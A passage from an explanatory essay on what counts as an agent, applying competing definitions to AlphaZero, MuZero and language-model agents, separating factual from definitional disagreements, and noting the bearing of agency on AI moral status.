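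*Agency as a functional kind* (Davoody Beni, 2026) argues for a different threshold. It holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, and that artificial systems can have it. If searching with supplied rules counts as making a model, AlphaZero appears to qualify, because it works out where moves lead even if it never plays them. MuZero qualifies more easily because it learned its model. So does a language-model agent that writes a game's rules as a program and tries out actions in it. AlphaZero therefore fails the previous threshold and probably passes this one. This difference comes from the definitions of an agent, since the facts about AlphaZero are agreed.

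### Disagreements about facts and about the word "agent"

If two people agree about how a system was trained, what happens inside it and how it would behave in any situation, but still disagree about whether it is an agent, they disagree about what "agent" means.

| Question | What it concerns | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does reward teach a language model to write early steps for their later effects? | Fact | Researchers can compare the model before and after reward training |
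| Does a model's written comparison of moves influence its choice? | Fact | Researchers can edit the comparison and see whether the choice changes |
| Does AlphaStar's network look ahead internally? | Fact | Probes and interventions could provide evidence |
| Could more self-play give AlphaZero wider goals? | Fact | It is a prediction about what training would produce |
| Is a network that only copied a chess engine an agent? | Meaning | Butlin's answer would be no even if its moves were identical to an agent's |
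| Does a thermostat have desires? | Meaning | Everyone agrees about how a thermostat works |
| Is the optimiser part of the agent? | Meaning | Both descriptions fit the same training |
| Must an agent have an individual history? | Meaning | People can agree about what a system remembers and still differ |

Sutton and Patel disagree about whether systems that start from imitation will lose to those that learn only from experience. This is a question of fact, which the performance of future systems could settle. They also disagree about whether predicting text counts as a goal, and the answer to that depends on what we mean by a goal.

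Philosophers also disagree about whether "agent" has a correct meaning to discover. Davoody Beni treats agency as a genuine kind with an essential property. Hallgren's *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (2026) treats calling something an agent as a modelling choice, justified by how well that choice predicts in a particular context. A commenter on *Agency is not a natural kind* doubts that the word's ethical, financial and psychological senses share a single concept.

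The definition of agency matters most when conclusions such as moral status depend on it. Long, Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that "robust agency" is enough for a system to matter morally for its own sake, and that some AI systems will have it in the near future. Such agency might involve certain forms of planning, reasoning or action selection. AlphaZero plans and selects actions, but few people would conclude that it can be wronged. Anyone who uses agency as a test of moral status therefore has to explain which of these abilities matters morally, and why.
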